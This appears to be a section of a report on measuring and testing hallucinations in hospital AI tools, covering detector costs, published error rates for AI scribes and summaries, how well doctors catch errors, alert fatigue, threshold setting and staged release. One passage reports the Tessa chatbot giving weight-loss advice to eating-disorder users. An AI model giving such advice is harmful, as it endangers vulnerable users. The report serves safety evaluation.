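| Self-evaluation | Grey-box | 1 (about 68 tokens) | 173.9 |
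| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Black-box | 5 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 5 | 443.8 |

Generating the samples accounts for nearly all the time in the last two rows. SAR, another sampling method, is listed at 5.1 seconds even though it needs the same five samples, so its timing probably excludes generating them. A hospital can expect SAR to take about as long as the other sampling methods.

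The samples averaged only 45 tokens. If the time rose in proportion to length, this machine would need more than five hours to generate five extra drafts for each of 100 letters of 2,000 tokens. On a rented model such as GPT-6 Astra, ten extra drafts cost about 12 times as much as one call to a judge.

A probe takes very little compute to run, but someone has to label its training data. If a hospital pharmacist needs two minutes to label each answer, 2,400 labels take 80 hours. Perplexity needs no training, but the hospital still has to label enough answers to choose a threshold.

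### Access to the model and access to evidence

OpenHalDet has no separate verifier that compares an answer with its source, so it can't show whether a hospital would gain more from a detector that reads the model's activations or one that checks answers against the patient's record. HalluMix, an earlier benchmark, mainly tests deployed systems that check whether supplied material supports a text, according to Li and colleagues. Ranking the two kinds of detector directly would require testing both on the same answers.

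The hospital can run that comparison itself. Suppose pharmacists label 400 letters and find hallucinations in 40. A check against the record catches 32 of these. A probe catches 24, but the record check already caught 20 of them, so adding the probe raises the total from 32 to 36. If the probe also flags 10% of the 360 correct letters, the pharmacists read up to 36 more correct letters to find four more with hallucinations. A probe with a good AUROC may therefore add little once the record check is in place.

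Extra access helps more with questions that no source settles, such as whether a particular herbal tea is safe with apixaban. In OpenHalDet, the best detector that used token probabilities beat the best black-box detector by 0.08 to 0.09 on the Qwen models, but the two differed by only about 0.01 on the Llama models. Using activations added another 0.04 to 0.07 when there were labelled answers from the same task to train on. A hospital with only a few dozen labelled answers should probably start with perplexity, even if it can read the activations.

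## Studies of deployed systems and their users

Detector benchmarks use answers that researchers collected for the purpose, so they don't show how often a product in daily use makes errors, or whether doctors notice errors in the letters they sign. About half of US non-federal acute care hospitals were using generative AI built into their record systems by the end of 2025, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of these tools. Users of Epic, which supplies record systems, request its chart summaries more than 16 million times a month.

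### What a 12% hallucination rate counts

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the results of their preprint. The 12% in its title is a share of claims ("atomic content units" in the preprint), not of summaries.

The researchers developed an automated detector on 30 summaries and tested it on five others, where its judgements matched physicians' on 96.95% of 295 claims. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in the remaining 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 or so claims in an average summary.

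If the detector was wrong about 3% of all claims, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% (if every mistake was a false alarm) to 15% (if every mistake was a missed hallucination). Five summaries are also too few to measure the detector's accuracy well. The rate also counts all hallucinations equally, whether they are wrong dates or wrong doses.

When the tool summarised the same material twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. The differences are not necessarily errors, because two summaries can select different true facts. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. That may be too much trust in a tool that averaged seven flagged claims per summary, although Yesil Science treats the figure as a sign of mistrust.

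### Clinical notes and AI scribes

Kim and colleagues borrowed their risk grades from Asgari and colleagues, who ran 18 experiments in which a model wrote 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) lacked evidence in the transcript. Asgari and colleagues rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Major omissions were more than three times as common, at 286.

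The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and the share of notes with an error would be much higher. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if the 191 errors fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The rate also averages over good and bad prompts. One prompt that had the model extract facts from the transcript before writing produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with four for an ordinary structured prompt. A later prompt with detailed style instructions produced one. Chance could plausibly explain the drop from four to one, but it is unlikely to explain the rise to 25.

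An ambient AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in live use at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They reported hallucinations, defined as made-up information that nobody had discussed, in 11.5% of the assessed notes and omissions in 18%. In 5.3% of the assessed notes, they rated an error as a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. The physicians checked the notes against their own memory of the consultations, usually on the same day, so the study counted only errors they noticed.

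In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. An AI model proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each error that the first had rated important enough to check, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. At least one error survived in 31.3% of notes. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", half the dose. In another, a scribe replaced ibuprofen in the medication list with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

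The 31.3% includes omissions and misplaced text, and the test conditions may account for some of it. The scribes had no patient records, which would usually supply the patient's name and sex in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

The reviewers' instructions mattered much more. On a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues kept the reviewing model and the evidence the same but replaced the instruction "refute if at all defensible" with the standard of an informal read before signing. The share of notes judged to contain an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the strict panel had accepted, but they also upheld all 13 of the rejected errors they saw in the same sittings. This suggests the strict count is too low, although clinicians asked to check a flag may tend to agree with it.

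Hallucination rates in summaries of existing records also depend on the definition used. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of 100 summaries by GPT-4, now an old model. The average harm score was only 0.57 out of 7. At Stanford, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received AI drafts of their patients' discharge summaries by email every morning for ten weeks (Stanford, 2026). The physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Their feedback recorded missing information in 25% of cases, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%. The hospital's definition counts any conflict with the record as a hallucination, so most of the factual mistakes would probably count too.

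| Study | What counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic tool, from Yesil Science | Claim that an automated detector flagged | Claim | 11.79% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Content without evidence in the transcript | Sentence | 1.47% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Made-up content that the physician noticed | Note | 11.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | Any error, including omissions, that survived strict review | Note | 31.3% |
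| GPT-4 emergency summaries | Hallucination, counted separately from inaccuracy | Summary | 42% |
| Stanford pilot, from epocrates | Made-up content, counted separately from factual mistakes | Summary | 2% |

These rates can't be ranked or averaged. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool its results for the same reason. Before comparing a supplier's rate with another product's, a hospital should ask what unit the rate is counted in and what instructions the reviewers were given.

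### Medical benchmarks and a clinician survey

Kim and colleagues also ran a survey and benchmarked 11 models on seven medical tasks. The median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. Size may explain much of the gap, because the medical models included MedGemma, which is much smaller than the leading general models. The result therefore does not show that medical training makes a model worse.

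Newer general-purpose models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6% without special prompting and more than 97% when asked to reason step by step. In an earlier version of the paper, recent models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also hallucinated less than older ones. The medians come from a generation of models that few hospitals would now choose. Even a current model's benchmark score would not show how often it makes errors in discharge letters, because the benchmark tests different tasks.

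A survey asked 70 clinicians about their experience with hallucinations. Of those who answered, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought hallucinations could harm patients. A clinician who had seen one error in a year counts the same as one who saw errors daily, so these figures don't measure how often errors occur. Clinicians who had encountered hallucinations may also have been more willing to respond.

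A test of public chatbots is closer to the hospital's second task, answering patients. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* checked 432 answers about heart failure against a clinical guideline. Reviewers found hallucinations in 40 of them (9.3%). DeepSeek had the fewest, in 6 of 108 answers, and Perplexity had the most, in 16 of 108. Perplexity is built around web search, so access to sources did not by itself prevent hallucinations.

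### Legal research and speech transcription

In the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents before answering. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies' products have changed since, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

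In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser contained whole phrases that nobody had said. They judged 38% of these invented phrases harmful, for example because they introduced violence.

Later AI scribes still fill gaps in the audio. In Fox and colleagues' 2026 audit, one patient's name was inaudible and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Another patient, who had chest pain, gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. This error is safer than the false allergy because any reader will notice it.

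### Harm without a false statement

A chatbot can harm users with advice that would pass a fact-check. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after it gave users weight-loss advice, including counting calories and weighing themselves regularly. This is common advice for people who want to lose weight, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

The hospital's assistant could fail in the same way. If a patient in distress asks how much apixaban would be dangerous, an accurate answer could do more harm than a vague one. The accurate answer would pass a check against guidance on medicines, so the hospital needs a separate rule that sends such messages to a person.

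Clinical notes can also mislead without containing a plainly false claim. The cardiology team found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer treatment. Continuing may well have been right, but the cardiologist had not advised it. *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) discusses notes that blur what a doctor observed, inferred and verified. In ten consultations without a physical examination, Fox and colleagues found that two of the scribes recorded patients' own descriptions as examination findings. A patient may really have had the rash recorded in the note, but a later doctor would wrongly believe that a colleague had seen it.

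An error in one document can then spread to others. HIT Consultant (2026) describes research at Mount Sinai in which models often accepted false claims placed in realistic hospital notes. If the hospital's assistant wrongly writes 5 mg in a signed letter, a model that later summarises the letter will probably repeat the wrong dose.

### Whether doctors catch errors in drafts

Hospitals usually rely on the doctor who signs a draft to correct it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that tested how well this works at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 discharged children to receive documents assembled from a template or drafted by an open-weight model. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

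Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). The samples are small, but the 95% intervals, about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, would not overlap if the errors were independent. The trial randomised patients between two ways of writing documents, not between types of error, so other differences could explain part of the gap. For example, clinicians may have cared less about some abbreviations.

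None of the discrepancies in the final records was rated seriously consequential. Families also understood the two kinds of document about equally well, with a difference of −0.01 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.10). These results are reassuring about harm in that one department, but less so about review as a safeguard. A wrong apixaban dose is more like a wrongly expanded abbreviation than an invented addition, because it replaces one plausible item with another.

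A pilot at NYU Langone covering 100 admissions suggests the same. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that residents changed a smaller share of AI-written hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI versions. Automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output, would explain this result. The result could also arise if the AI drafts began with more errors and residents caught the same share of errors in both.

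Editing can also remove good material. JUCM reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote notes by hand and later edited AI drafts for the same 50 cases. On a five-point scale for completeness, the edited drafts scored 4.23, higher than the handwritten notes (4.03) but slightly lower than the unedited drafts (4.34).

Users' approval of a model's output is a poor substitute for checking it for errors. In a study at Imperial College London, 12 doctors who did not know who had written each summary approved 92% of AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of clinicians' summaries. This is good evidence that the AI summaries read well enough to sign, but not, on its own, that the doctors would have noticed a plausible wrong dose.

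Edit counts can miss errors. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 AI notes (14.9%) entirely unchanged, and individual physicians changed from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words on average. An unchanged note may be correct, or the physician may not have read it closely. To tell the difference, the hospital has to compare a sample of signed letters with the record.

Error reports from users are not dependable. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (2025) describes an assistant that a European hospital tested with 28 physicians before 1,028 staff adopted it. Feedback fell after the pilot, even though users held 14,910 conversations with the assistant in five months. Complaints may therefore fall because staff stop reporting errors, even if the assistant makes just as many.

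### Confidence scores, highlights and warnings

A detector's usefulness to readers depends on what it highlights. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions from a model. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change helped them work faster and make more targeted edits. This fits the earlier evidence that low probability often reflects a choice of wording. It is also a reason for the hospital to highlight doses that conflict with the record instead of every low-probability token.

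Statements of uncertainty can help lay readers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. Answers that began with a first-person phrase like the one in the title made participants agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The researchers controlled when the phrase appeared, whereas a real assistant may sound certain when it is wrong. Its confident false answers would then look more trustworthy beside answers that carry a warning.

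Citations help only readers who open them and can judge whether the source supports the claim. Magesh and colleagues found that some answers to legal questions cited real sources that did not support their claims. A patient who sees a link to an NHS page under an answer about ibuprofen may take the link as proof that the answer is correct.

Accurate models don't guarantee good decisions by the public either. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Given these descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group that used its usual sources. The models were older than today's, and the participants were imagining an illness. Neither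 this experiment nor the one on uncertain wording tested people in distress, who may describe symptoms less clearly and be less able to question the reply.

The main danger of warnings for doctors is that there are too many. Suppose 100 letters contain 2,000 claims, 75 of them hallucinated. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag 60 of the 75, along with about 193 correct claims, so only 24% of its flags would be right. A doctor without warnings who catches 27% of errors, the rate for abbreviations in the children's trial, would find 20 of the 75. The table shows what happens if a doctor with warnings corrects every error behind the flags they open and stops checking the rest of each letter.

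| Flags the doctor opens | Hallucinated claims found |
|---|---|
| All | 60 |
| Half | 30 |
| A quarter | 15 |
| 4% | 2 |

In this example, warnings do more good than harm only if the doctor opens more than 0.27 / 0.80 ≈ 34% of them. Doctors may open fewer. A podcast on the website that published Bahamonde's essay is about why doctors ignore "up to 96 percent" of alerts in record systems. That figure is an upper limit for alerts of all kinds, and doctors may pay more attention to a rare warning that shows the letter's "5 mg" beside the record's "2.5 mg".

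## Testing before release where errors can hurt people

A hospital can find out how its own doctors respond to warnings before any patient depends on them. It can also measure how often the assistant makes mistakes on local records, which it cannot learn from published rates. It should write down which results would stop the release before it starts testing, because people find it easier to excuse a bad result once they have put months into a project.

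### Harms and the people who bear them

The first step is a list of possible errors, with the person each would hurt and anyone who could notice in time.

| Error | Possible harm | Who could notice in time |
|---|---|---|
| The letter doubles the apixaban dose | Serious bleeding | The doctor who signs it, or a pharmacist |
| The letter leaves out apixaban | Stroke | The doctor who signs it, or the patient's GP |
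| The assistant tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe | Bleeding | Probably nobody |
| The assistant tells a patient who is bleeding to wait | Delayed emergency care | Probably nobody |
| The detector flags too many correct sentences | Late letters and tired pharmacists | Pharmacists |

An assistant that answers patients directly needs stricter tests than a model that drafts letters for a doctor to read first, even where the errors are equally serious. Nobody checks the assistant's answers before patients see them.

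Some harms occur because the assistant lacks information it needs. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah. Drug Topics (2026) reports the objection that it cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. The hospital's assistant cannot see a patient's bruises, so it could correctly repeat the prescribed dose of apixaban to someone who needs urgent care, and no check of the text would find a hallucination.

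### Collecting and labelling cases

The test cases should come from the hospital's own records and patient messages, with the abbreviations, misspellings and blank fields left in. The meaning of a term depends on the setting. In DNV's example, a "pig" stuck in a pipe is an inspection device to a pipeline engineer and an animal to most other people. In a hospital, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

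A random sample will contain few patients from rare groups. If 1% of patients have severe kidney disease, only about 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen letters will be for them. The hospital should collect extra letters for such patients, then weight each group's results by its real share of patients. Suppose the assistant makes a harmful error in 4% of letters for these patients and 0.5% of the others. The overall rate is 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%. Without the weighting, a test set in which half the letters were for kidney patients would give a rate of 2.25%.

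Test cases for patients' questions should include messages from people who are confused, distressed or not fluent in English, and from relatives writing on a patient's behalf. The hospital can take these from past messages after removing names and other identifying details. It should not send vulnerable patients unchecked answers to find out whether the answers are harmful.

Two pharmacists then label each case independently, using the hospital's written definition, and a third person settles disagreements. Some cases need other experts, such as a kidney specialist for patients on dialysis or crisis staff for messages about self-harm. The hospital can also plant 20 known errors among the cases. If the pharmacists find only 16, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real errors too.

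### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 sentences, or about 500 letters, and 2% of the sentences are hallucinated. The detector has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags (14%) are correct, and the detector misses 40 hallucinations. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 49 correct sentences for every hallucinated one. The detector can become more tiresome to use as the assistant improves, because a larger share of the flags will be false. If only 0.5% of the assistant's sentences were hallucinated, the same detector would raise 40 correct flags and 995 false ones, so fewer than 4% would be correct.

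### Setting the threshold from costs

The hospital can choose a threshold by deciding how many minutes of pharmacist time it would spend to stop one hallucination from reaching a patient. The table uses invented results for three thresholds and assumes that each flag takes one minute to check.

| Threshold | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | Sentences to check | Time | Extra minutes per extra hallucination caught |
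|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 414 | 7 hours | – |
| Middle | 160 | 40 | 1,140 | 19 hours | 18 |
| Low | 190 | 10 | 3,130 | 52 hours | 66 |
| None (read everything) | 200 | 0 | 10,000 | 167 hours | 687 |

Going from the high threshold to the middle one adds 726 minutes of checking and catches 40 more hallucinations, or about 18 minutes for each. Going from the middle threshold to the low one takes 66 minutes for each additional hallucination caught. A hospital that would spend 30 minutes to prevent an average hallucination should choose the middle threshold. To prevent a wrong dose of apixaban, it might well spend more than 687 minutes, or about 11 hours. In that case no threshold is low enough, and a person or a program should check every dose.

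The table also assumes that pharmacists correct every hallucination they read, which doctors in the children's emergency trial did not do. If pharmacists corrected only half, each figure in the last column would double, and the high threshold would be the better choice at 30 minutes per hallucination.

The calculation is simpler if the detector's scores are calibrated, so that 5% of sentences with a score of 0.05 are hallucinated. It's then worth checking a sentence when:

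probability of a hallucination > cost of a check / cost of a miss

With times of 1 and 30 minutes, the threshold is 1/30, or about 3.3%. The threshold in the abstention rule also depends on how serious an error is.

Raw detector scores are often not calibrated. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, correct them with labelled examples before setting a threshold. They also make the correction depend on the type of input, because scores can be right on average but wrong for a particular group, as conformal guarantees can. If the scores overstate the risk for common medicines and understate it for rare ones, reviewers using a single threshold will waste time on answers about common medicines and never see some hallucinations about rare ones.

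Calibrating groups one at a time does not work well when a sentence belongs to several groups, as a sentence about a rare medicine for a patient with kidney disease might. Valentin and colleagues use multicalibration, a method that allows groups to overlap. A small hospital, however, may have enough labelled errors for only two or three groups.

### Testing the threshold on new cases

A threshold chosen because it worked well on one set of letters will usually work less well on others. The hospital should therefore set it on one part of the labelled cases and measure recall and false alarms on another. All the letters for one patient should go in the same part, because they repeat the same medicines and often the same sentences.

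Test results are more likely to mislead the hospital when it compares many options. Valentin and colleagues combine several detector scores and search for the best combination within a fixed computing budget. Ten scores can form 1,023 combinations, and on a small sample one of them will probably look excellent by luck.

The second part also has to contain enough hallucinations. Suppose 40 of its 2,000 sentences are hallucinated and the detector catches 32. Its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. At 65% recall, the detector would miss 70 of the 200 hallucinations in the earlier example instead of 40.

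### Testing the assistant together with its reviewers

A detector's recall does not show how many errors reach patients, since doctors may dismiss a correct flag or notice an error that the detector missed. The hospital can measure this in a test copy of the record system by giving doctors draft letters whose errors the testers already know. These should be errors the assistant made in earlier cases, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The doctors should have as much time and as many interruptions as they do on the ward.

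Suppose they correct 90% of flagged hallucinations and 27% of unflagged ones. Of the 200 hallucinations in the earlier example, the number left in the signed letters is:

160 × 10% + 40 × 73% = 16 + 29 = 45

The detector missed more than half of the remaining errors. The hospital should run the same test without the detector. If doctors who see no flags read more carefully and leave fewer than 45 errors, the detector makes the letters less safe.

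Doctors who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so 45 is likely to be too low.

### Running silently beside current practice

In a silent trial, the assistant drafts a letter for every patient who goes home, but doctors write their own letters and never see the drafts. The assistant also answers patients' questions, but its answers stay hidden and staff reply as usual. The trial exposes the assistant to situations that a collected test set may lack, such as results that arrive after the draft or a prescription that changes on the morning the patient leaves.

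Doctors' own letters contain errors too, so pharmacists should label errors in both the assistant's drafts and the doctors' letters without knowing who wrote which. Small differences are hard to measure. If pharmacists find harmful errors in 12 of 1,500 drafts and 9 of 1,500 doctors' letters, the rates are 0.8% and 0.6%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points lower for the assistant to 0.8 points higher, so either could be safer.

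Pharmacists need a way to act on the errors they find. If the assistant's draft has the right dose and the doctor's letter has the wrong one, someone has to call the patient. A silent trial can't show whether doctors would rely too much on the drafts, known as automation bias, because no doctor sees them.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the true rate of harmful errors is r and the cases are independent. The chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

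(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a hundred clean letters show only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the hospital needs about 3,000 clean letters. If it discharges 50 patients a day, collecting that many letters takes 60 days, and checking them at ten minutes each takes 500 hours.

The test gets longer if an error turns up:

| Harmful errors found | Letters needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
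|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

The hospital should decide how many letters to test before it starts. If it keeps adding letters until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. If it corrects the prompt after an error, it needs to test the new prompt on new letters, because the correction was written with an error from the original 3,000 in mind.

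The bound assumes that the cases are independent, but one misread record can cause errors in several sentences of the same letter. If 3,000 sentences come from 150 letters of 20 sentences each, and the correlation between errors in the same letter is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 1,030 independent sentences, and the bound rises to 0.29%. Letters can also share a cause of error, such as a ward template that always puts the old dose first.

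The bound also depends on how accurate the labels are. If pharmacists notice only 80% of harmful errors, 3,000 letters with no recorded error show a rate below about 0.125%, not 0.1%. Like a conformal guarantee, the bound holds on average across cases, not for each group. If only 30 of the 3,000 letters are for patients with severe kidney disease, the rate for those patients could still be almost 10%.

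An error rate that meets the target can still mean injuries. At a rate of 0.1%, a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year could send 20 with a harmful error. The calculation counts those 20 equally, whether they lead to a bruise or a death. It also applies only to the kinds of patients, questions and records in the test, and only to the version of the model that wrote the letters.

### Releasing in stages

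A Utah pilot shows how staged release can work. Nolla Health's system, which began a one-year pilot in October 2026, issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

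Doctronic's pilot started in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each medication category, then 10% of later cases. If a set of reviews finds no errors, the rule of three gives roughly how high the error rate could still be.

| Stage | Rate of harmful errors that a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Above about 3% |
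| Nolla, 500 patients | Above about 0.6% |
| Doctronic, first 250 renewals in a category | Above about 1.2% in that category |

These modest assurances may be enough for Nolla because its system covers only adults whose acne is not severe, and it chooses among approved treatments applied to the skin. A mistake will usually be mild, and a review the next day can still correct it. The same stages would be much too short for apixaban, where a day on the wrong dose matters more and the hospital might want to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

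The published evidence on the pilots is mainly how often doctors agreed with the AI. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the AI passed the other 28% to a physician. So in about 6 of every 100 requests (72 × 9%), the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewer did not agree with. Some of these may have been harmless differences of opinion, and reviewers may have approved some bad renewals. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

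Public Citizen (2026), a US consumer group, objects to the design of such pilots, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". When doctors review only 10% of cases, a harmful renewal has a 90% chance of escaping review. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before its own launch.

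In a cautious first stage, a hospital pharmacist would check every signed letter before the patient leaves, and staff would approve every answer before a patient sees it. In a second stage, the assistant could answer questions about matters such as tablet storage without approval, while staff would still approve anything about doses, bleeding or other medicines. Reviewing answers afterwards helps only if the hospital can reach the patient, so an anonymous chat service should not move past the first stage.

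Later samples have to be large enough to reveal a problem. If 1% of letters contain a harmful error and a pharmacist reads 20 random letters a week, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%. That chance reaches 95% over 15 weeks. After a single serious error, the hospital should move the assistant back a stage while it looks for the cause.

### What regulators require

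The Utah pilots run under agreements that relax particular state rules for one product for a limited period. Nolla's agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) lasts 12 months and is explicitly not a state endorsement. The company must follow its agreed safety protocol, and any change to it needs written approval from all parties. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output. That clause gives it a financial reason to find errors early, and a hospital could ask for a similar clause in its contract with a supplier.

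A state agreement cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before launch. A British hospital should settle the same questions with the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, before patients use its assistant. The answers may differ between a tool that drafts letters for a doctor and one that advises patients directly.

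California treats those two uses differently. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals there have had to tell patients when generative AI produced a message with clinical information, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a signed discharge letter would need no notice, but an automatic answer about ibuprofen would. This exemption depends on reviewers catching errors, and evidence from hospitals suggests they often don't.

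The European Union has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An untested assistant can still harm people during the delay, and laws on medical devices and negligence still apply.

Lawyers face a similar problem with drafts that look finished. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* in June 2026. The SRA expects human review of AI-assisted work and requires an authorised person to keep ultimate responsibility for it. The guidance sets no new standards and no fixed amount of checking. For high-risk work, a supervisor may need some awareness of every file. For routine work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes work the junior person did not ask the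 supervisor to look at.

If hospital pharmacists read only the letters the detector flags, they won't learn what it misses, so the weekly sample has to include unflagged letters.

In August 2026 the SRA followed with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which states that solicitors are responsible for false citations whatever tool produced them, and that supervisors may be in breach too. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to New Law Journal. These reports show that unchecked output still reaches courts and clients, but not how often, because nobody knows how many documents solicitors wrote with AI or how many errors went unreported. No comparison shows whether firms that follow the guidance make fewer errors.

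### Repeating the tests after a change

The 3,000 clean letters are evidence about one version of the system. A new model, a changed prompt or a new record system can bring new errors, so after any such change the hospital should rerun its labelled cases, collect new ones, reset the threshold and return to the first stage of release. It should keep every harmful error as a permanent test, but passing those tests is not enough, since a developer may have adjusted the prompt to fix those particular errors.

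A provider may retire a model before a hospital has had time to test its replacement. When Google gave four weeks' notice that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hospital with 50 discharges a day could have collected only 1,400 letters in that time, enough to rule out an error rate above about 0.2%. The hospital can prepare by running a likely successor alongside the old model without using its letters. It also needs enough staff to go back to writing letters without a model for a few weeks.

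Changes outside the model can also cause errors. In a fictional case study from the SRA, a law firm uses a template to advise clients on a developer's homes. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, and the firm gives wrong advice for more than five years because the supervising partner never samples the work. A hospital assistant that relies on a saved copy of medicines guidance could fail the same way, even if its answers always match the copy.

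### Grounds for not deploying

Sometimes the hospital can't run a large enough test. If an error could kill and the hospital wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 letters without such an error, which would take more than 16 years at 50 a day. It would have to remove the risk another way, such as by having a program copy doses from the record, or not let the assistant write that part of the letter.

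The review may also take more time than the hospital has. The middle threshold in the earlier example needs 19 hours of checking for every 500 letters. If the pharmacy can spare only ten hours, it could raise the threshold until the work fits, but it would then miss more errors for a reason unrelated to patient safety. If drafting, checking and correcting the letters takes at least as long as writing them by hand, there is little benefit to justify the risk.

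A good average result doesn't justify releasing an assistant that fails a particular group. The hospital could exclude patients with severe kidney disease, because their records identify them, but it can't reliably exclude people in distress, who may begin with an ordinary question about their tablets. If the assistant handles these conversations badly in testing, the hospital should keep the question service closed, even if the letters are ready for release.
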